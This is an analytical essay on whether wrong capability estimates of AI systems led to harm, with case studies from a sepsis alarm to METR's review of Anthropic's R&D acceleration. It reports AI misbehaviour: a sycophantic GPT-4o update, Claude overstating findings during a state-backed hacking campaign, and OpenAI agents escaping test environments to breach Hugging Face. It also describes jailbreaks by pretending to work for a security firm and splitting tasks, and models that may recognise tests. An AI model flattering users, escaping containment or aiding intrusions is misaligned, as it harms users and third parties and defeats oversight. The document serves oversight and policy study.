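Retesting old models would show how often developers misjudge them, but not whether the mistakes hurt anyone. People can also do damage with a model whose abilities the developer judged correctly. Blaming a harm on a wrong estimate therefore takes more than showing that both occurred. Four questions help:

1. Did anyone estimate what the system could do?
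2. Was the estimate wrong, or did its owner keep it from people who needed it?
3. Did someone rely on it when deciding to release or use the system?
4. Would a third party probably have caught the error?

If someone relied on a wrong estimate, it probably contributed to any misuse or misapplication that followed. This supports third-party assessment only if outside assessors would have made a more accurate estimate.

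### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula far simpler than a chatbot, but it was proprietary, so hospitals had to take its accuracy largely on trust.

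Epic measured the accuracy of its sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's documents and other data it had reported put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, in what they described as the model's first independent validation (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

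At the setting the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalisations and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 18%. The model missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 cases, and roughly seven out of eight alarms were false.

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Epic may have correctly estimated how well the model predicted sepsis as defined by those codes, but this wasn't what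 doctors needed to know.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from an alarm based on that order.

An outside check could have caught the problem before hospitals bought Epic's sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A single study might therefore have misled a hospital into concluding that the model was useless or that Epic's estimate was right.

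Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Epic measured its AUC at 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the vendor's estimate. But when the new version was set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged were false positives. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

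The wrong estimate hurt a patient only if staff were less watchful because they trusted the alarm, if false alarms distracted them, or if the hospital had passed over a better alternative. The 1,700 missed cases don't measure this harm, because a hospital that had known the original model's true accuracy would still not have had a better version of it, only a different alarm or none.

If staff waited for the alarm in 1% of the missed cases, and the delay killed one in 20 of those patients, about one person would have died. If staff waited in 10%, eight or nine would have. A study of accuracy cannot show how often staff waited or how often the delay was fatal, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure effects on deaths.

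### A detector for AI-written text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised more than 98% accuracy on text from all kinds of AI programs (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025 the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported. Its complaint cited independent testing that found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

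An editor who checked 100 blog posts with the tool would have expected about two mistakes, but at 53% accuracy there would be 47. If half the posts were by AI, random guessing would have been almost as accurate.

The FTC also alleged that Workado advertised the model as trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when it could effectively classify only academic writing. If so, the tool might have failed on the material that many customers wanted to check. A third party could have discovered this in a day or two by testing the tool on a few hundred ordinary web pages.

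Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Mondaq. Workado must now have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well such a product works, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement, as the FTC explained. The case gives good reason to think that customers bought a tool because of an inaccurate figure, but it concerned advertising and did not depend on what happened to writers whose work the tool wrongly flagged.

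### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Epic and Workado each sold a tool for one job. Users of a general-purpose chatbot choose the job themselves, which makes it harder to know what to test.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, and gave an unusually frank account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

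The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Neither the tests nor the trial measured sycophancy properly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

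This is the clearest example here of a developer relying on a faulty evaluation, because the developer admitted it. However, the evaluation was wrong about how the model tended to behave, not about what it could do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly violated OpenAI's own specification for its models, which has a section on sycophancy. An outside assessor could have turned that section into a test and would probably have found the problem.

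It is less clear that OpenAI would have brought in an outside assessor. At the time it used external red teams for frontier models and for risky new kinds of product, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. A law that required assessment only for new frontier models might not have covered the update either.

OpenAI also disclosed that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests of hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. A model could therefore pass the tests that could block its launch and still be unreliable for honest users. OpenAI has since promised to let reliability and personality problems block a launch.

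OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. Its account describes a risk to these users but does not identify anyone the update harmed.

### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, mostly with standard open-source tools.

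The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. This was a failure of safeguards, which can happen even when the developer knows exactly what its model can do.

Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the group used, or mention any capability estimate made before that version's release. Its newest models at the time belonged to the Claude 4 family. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic concluded that their cyber capabilities were not "catastrophically risky". Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 public hacking challenges at least once in 30 attempts, and two of four exercises that involved attacking several machines on a network. The group's handful of intrusions was serious, but it does not contradict Anthropic's conclusion, which was about catastrophic risk.

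There is some reason to suspect an underestimate. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a scenario in which AI could let elite attackers carry out many more operations in parallel, which is close to what happened. When it announced the campaign, Anthropic also remarked on how quickly cyber capabilities had developed at scale, even though its own tests had shown them doubling in six months. But the pace of progress can surprise developers even if they haven't misjudged a particular model.

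Even a higher estimate might not have changed the release, because Anthropic's policy set no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. For Opus 4.1, an incremental update, the company ran only some of its cyber tests and arranged no new tests by governments. It also justified releasing models with cyber abilities by arguing that defenders need them.

American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before release, including for cyber risks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), produced with the outside firm Pattern Labs, appeared two months before Anthropic detected the campaign. If the group used Opus 4, third-party testing did not stop them. If they used Opus 4.1, one could argue that governments should have tested that update too, although it scored only slightly better.

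Claude's output also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes listed credentials as obtained when they didn't work, so the attackers had to check the results.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as a security incident during a model evaluation. The breach was neither misuse nor misapplication, because no criminal directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face and no customer had trusted them with work they could not do.

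OpenAI presumably ran the evaluation believing that its test environment would contain its models, and that belief was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

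The record therefore points more to warnings that OpenAI did not act on than to a wrong capability test result. OpenAI may have been slow to respond when an agent misbehaved because it thought its agents couldn't do much harm, but this is a guess.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance professor at Johns Hopkins University, see the incident as a reason to require independent verification. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to check whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. They note that one of the models was already public and another was still in testing. A verifier with continuing access would not have had to wait for a release, and might have seen the earlier warnings and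 insisted on stronger containment.

METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards and published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their review was not designed to determine whether an outsider present in May would have noticed the problem.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Overestimating a danger can also do harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

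The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The dispute was over how much this would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had made a similar argument on the evening of the suspension, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

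If Anthropic is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the government overestimated the danger. The model underneath Fable 5 was very good at hacking, so this would not strictly be a false alarm. The disagreement was about what the safeguards had let through.

Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, so the decision to lift them does not show whether officials accepted the comparison with weaker models or were satisfied with the fix. Public users went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.

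An outside team found the bypass, as supporters of third-party assessment would hope. But it would also have helped if an independent tester had run the same prompts on other models before the government acted, which would have taken far less time than the suspension lasted.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The answers to the four questions are:

| Case | Was there an estimate? | Was it wrong or undisclosed? | Did the decision rest on it? | Would a third party probably have caught the error? |
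|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Yes, the vendor's | Much too high at some hospitals | Probably, where hospitals did no test of their own | Yes, but results varied by hospital |
| Workado | An advertised figure, allegedly without good evidence | Allegedly wrong for general text | Probably, for some buyers | Yes, with a small test |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, of usefulness and behaviour | Wrong about sycophancy | Yes, OpenAI admitted it | Probably, if OpenAI had asked one to look |
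| Espionage campaign | Yes for Claude 4, but the version used is unknown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; outsiders had tested Opus 4 |
| Hugging Face breach | Only an apparent assumption that the test environment would hold | The assumption was wrong | Probably, for the decision to run the test | Perhaps, with access to the earlier warnings |
| Fable 5 suspension | Yes, the government's implied view of what the bypass made possible | Disputed | Apparently | Yes, if it was an error, by testing other models |

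The evidence on misapplication is fairly strong up to the point where people used the product, but much weaker on whether anyone was injured as a result. Epic's and Workado's customers had figures that did not hold for the way many of them would use the tools, and outsiders could have discovered this with ordinary methods. Both tools did one narrow job, so they are only a rough guide to how people misapply general-purpose models.

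None of these cases shows that a missed hazard led to misuse. Only the espionage campaign involved deliberate misuse, and nothing in the public record connects it to a wrong capability estimate. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists, because developers cannot monitor people who run open-weight models and attacks can go unnoticed.

Neither of the two cases of unexpected behaviour clearly shows a wrong estimate leading to harm. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, but its link to a capability estimate is speculative. The link between a faulty evaluation and GPT-4o's release is about as clear as it could be, but the resulting harm is uncertain.

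These are also cases that somebody noticed and had a reason to investigate, so they can show how a wrong estimate might lead to harm, but not how often it does.

### What incident records would need to contain

Better records could settle many of these questions. For each incident, a useful record would include:

- the exact version of the model, with its tools, settings and safeguards
- the capability estimate made before release, with its date, the test conditions and who did the testing
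- how the developer used the estimate, and what it would have done had the estimate been different
- what users had been told about the model, and whether they relied on it
- what the same people could have done with an older model or no model
- the damage, and when anyone first noticed a warning sign

Comparing the model with older ones is probably the hardest part, but Anthropic's work on Fable 5 shows one way to do it. In the espionage case, investigators could give the attackers' tasks to several older models in a closed environment. If the older models did nearly as well, even a serious underestimate of the newer model's abilities would have made little difference. A hospital group could test a sepsis alarm by switching it on in different hospitals at random times and comparing deaths before and after.

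A register of incidents alone would not show whether underestimates had led to misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 models and underestimate 20 of them. Criminals seriously misuse four of those 20, and 16 of the 80 that developers judged correctly. A register of misuse that followed an underestimate would list four cases. But the rate of misuse is 20% in both groups, so the underestimates appear to have made no difference. Investigators need the estimates for every release, including the harmless ones, to compare these rates.

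Even then, the two groups might differ in other ways. Developers might underestimate their most capable models most often, and those models might attract more criminals regardless of the estimates. Investigators would need to compare models of similar ability with similar safeguards.

Someone also has to notice an incident before reporting it. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the 2026 breaches only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies during a contractor's misconfigured tests, and Anthropic discovered this only when it went back through its records months later. A duty to report incidents would not have helped before then. Developers would also need to keep detailed logs of their tests and search them regularly.

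## What third parties find when they check developers' claims

A third party can check a developer's claim without retesting the model, by asking whether the evidence supports it. Anyone can do this with published evidence, but outsiders need the developer's permission to see unpublished evidence. In 2025 several researchers compared what developers had published with what readers would need to know. In the second half of 2026 METR could check much more, because Anthropic let it examine internal data for eleven weeks.

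### Scores without an argument

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published results from dangerous-capability tests on their leading models. All three drew conclusions that readers could not derive from those results.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. o3 scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological weapons, but had not got there yet. It did not say what test result would have led it to a different conclusion. The conclusion may have been justified, since the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that good written answers do not always help people in a laboratory, but OpenAI did not make that argument.

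Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests. It judged the model safe on the grounds that the model could not consistently get people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it did not explain how the scores showed this. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stronger biological safeguards, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

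Some of the scores were also too low. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but its test results were bad evidence for that conclusion.

Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks and its successor, 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind raised one of its own AI research scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by giving the model several attempts.

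These examples show that readers can learn little from a score without knowing how the developer got it. They are hand-picked, so they can't show how often developers make such mistakes.

### Three reports and one checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. The criteria include whether the developer gives the number of questions, describes how it elicited the model's best performance, compares the model with human experts, and says what result would disprove its conclusion.

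For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

Taking the best reporting from any of the three developers, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partially satisfied, eight of them fully. But no developer did nearly that well on a single test:

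| Model report | Best result for any one test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of biology research questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-related questions | 5 of 19 |

Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two developers included.

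None of the developers met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating concretely what would disprove the conclusion. The incomplete description of elicitation is probably the most serious problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

Reed and colleagues also showed that small omissions can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement of about a quarter. The version OpenAI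 used may have been too easy to tell the two models apart. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human results, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which gave the model an advantage in that comparison. Even so, readers who know that a model performs at expert level are probably more likely to ask why the developer thinks it is safe than readers who know only that it beats its predecessor.

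The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was presumably worse. But the three companies wrote theirs before STREAM existed, and McCaslin also helped write the standard, so the omissions she found are not surprising. The checklist covers only benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies. It also measures transparency, not accuracy, so a developer could satisfy every criterion and still underestimate its model's capabilities.

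### With and without safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to see what it is capable of, or afterwards, to see what a user can get out of it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both. A model that looks safe may just not be very capable, so its results don't show whether the safeguards would work on a stronger one. If it looks safe only because it refuses to answer, the results don't show how much harm could follow if an attacker got around the refusals.

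Most of the companies they reviewed reported at most one of the two:

| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from "low-refusal" versions it did not clearly define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None reported | None reported |

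The researchers ran two tests on four models. In one, they asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were innocent enough not to trigger the safeguards. In the other, they turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 55% and 45% of the questions correctly, and each complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests.

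GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only the knowledge test is considered. On the compliance test alone, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but someone who stole o1's weights and removed its safeguards would have the more knowledgeable model. The researchers stress that this was not a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to versions without safeguards, and knowing the answers to chemistry questions is far from enough to make a weapon. The study makes a better case for reporting both results than for ranking the four models.

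Some developers published almost nothing to check. Meta's only public evidence that Llama 3.1 was safe in chemistry and biology was its statement that it had not detected meaningful uplift. For Llama 4, Meta said that it had tested for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results. Other reports came late. When OpenAI was already using o3 in its Deep Research product, it had disclosed only that it rated the model's risk as medium and would publish a system card later. The o3 report appeared on 16 April 2025. A late report can still help researchers, but it can't help people who had to decide whether to rely on the product before the report came out.

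### Picking the best score

A published score can also mislead when the developer has withheld others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

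Some of those versions were presumably better than others, and picking the best is a sensible way to develop a product, but every score also contains some luck. If all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above the true value, or about 20 points if luck typically moved a score by 10 points either way.

A developer wants a high score on a ranking that customers read, but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous capabilities. Selective reporting could then make a hazardous model look harmless. An outside assessor can prevent this by listing every planned test in advance and reporting all the results. Readers of the finished system card cannot tell whether this has happened, because the card does not show how many other tests were run.

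### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR examined a different claim, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). If models help a company build better models, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this speedup is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information*.

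From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it could see, which included:

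- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the computing power used for training, and how efficiently Anthropic used it
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which improvements
- surveys of how much faster employees thought AI made them
- the amount of code each team produced and how much it spent on running AI agents

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR published its findings on 5 November, in an assessment of the pace of research and a separate review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but omits most of the evidence behind them, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

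### Is progress twice as fast?

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval captures only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

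The index also has weaknesses that more data would not fix. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

Besides the index, METR used interviews and surveys, which suggested a similar speed-up, though some of that evidence was poor. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these figures very little weight because people answered with little thought and a faster employee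 does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

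METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than by doing research on its own.

METR also did not find anything that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Readers cannot judge how much to worry about this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

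### What Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately

Anthropic had said in a Risk Report published on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

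Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly 2 than as less than 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

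Anthropic's public wording was defensible as its best guess, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, which matters when the threshold is 2. The uncertainty in these measurements is far larger than the 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic evidently knew this, because it said in the non-public version that it might have passed the threshold.

Careful readers could detect some of the doubt in the public report. The day after it appeared, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that Anthropic still called the risk from automated R&D "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had outgrown its best tests. The LessWrong post noted that the report showed capability growth accelerating. Neither writer could tell from the report how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

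Anthropic gave further estimates with two later models. They cover different dates and sets of models, and may not all measure quite the same thing:

| Source | Period or models covered | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, public version, published 14 August | To 15 July 2026 | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| Risk Report, private version | To 15 July 2026 | Just under 2 times, and plausibly more |
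| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Available evidence when Opus 5.5 came out | At least 1.5 times, according to thezvi |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Excludes newer unreleased models that METR saw | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, published 5 November | To October 2026, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |

The September figure of "at least 1.5" is a lower limit that a true value of 1.97 would satisfy, so it does not necessarily mean the estimate fell after August. Infobae reports that METR said its figure was higher than Anthropic's because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is therefore not a sign that Anthropic had hidden a faster rate in the Haiku card.

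Those models are among the main things that METR could see and the public could not. The Indian Express lists three by codename: Model 2, which Anthropic finished training in July, Model 3, finished in August to September, and Model 4, finished in September to October. According to thezvi, once these unreleased models are on the chart, it no longer holds that Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in the rate. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that it was.

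### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

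The 1.9 figure includes models that Anthropic finished after July, so it doesn't settle what was true that month. The 1.97 in Anthropic's own private report is better evidence for July. For the autumn, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the formal review. Based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

The August claim is hard to check partly because it is unclear what should count. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. On that reading, only the acceleration caused by AI should count. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI would be responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If the threshold refers to the total rate of progress, the relevant figure is 1.9. Given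 the uncertainty, either figure could be above or below 2.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers probably already had some help from AI. The speed-up would be larger if measured against a period without such help. Even a precise numerical threshold can leave a lot open to dispute, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from crossing this one, was the first to decide how to measure it.

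### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He did not claim that METR had made a mistake.

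He also accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He thought revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have given away commercial secrets and shown other companies how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for the August wording, because telling the public that the estimate was just under 2 and might exceed it would not have shown competitors how to go faster.

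McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. For that analysis to be a useful check on METR, Anthropic would need to state which definition of the threshold it uses, give its estimates for both July and October, and explain any difference between them.

### Earlier reviews, including ones that agreed with the developer

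METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before and judged them more favourably on sabotage than on automated research. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own to undermine the people or organisations using it.

| Anthropic's report | METR's verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Agreed with the conclusion | Parts of the argument and the quality of some evidence |
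| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | The model might recognise tests, and some bad behaviour might go undetected |
| Automated R&D, February 2026 | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Too much weight on a staff survey |
| Automated R&D, August 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold |

In the first case, METR (2025) examined redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. An unofficial summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev says that METR and an internal Anthropic review team both eventually endorsed this conclusion but raised concerns about the evidence. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted version and reviewed the original report and a revised draft.

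The public has more reason to trust a developer's conclusion when a reviewer with access to the private evidence agrees with it. This agreement is less useful if the reviewer and the developer miss the same problem, for example if Opus 4.6 recognised the tests and behaved better as a result.

The automated R&D review from May was much more critical. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and how people tend to answer such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR concluded that roughly this was happening six months later.

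METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, some of which METR had seen during other work. But a conclusion can be correct even if the report does not support it, and on the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

A review also finds problems only in the areas it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious lapse covered in a different part of the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were not running on a large body of contractors' conversations. Anthropic failed to notice this for eleven months, then disclosed it itself. METR's four reviews dealt with sabotage and automated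 research, so they could not be expected to uncover it. An auditor asked to confirm that the classifiers were running could probably have found the gap from a sample of the logs.

### How often does inside access change the conclusion?

METR did not reject Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk outright in any of the four reviews. In one it found the judgement poorly supported, and in another it accepted the judgement but disputed whether the company was still below its threshold. Inside access therefore changed what METR was willing to say about the evidence more often than it changed METR's view of the danger.

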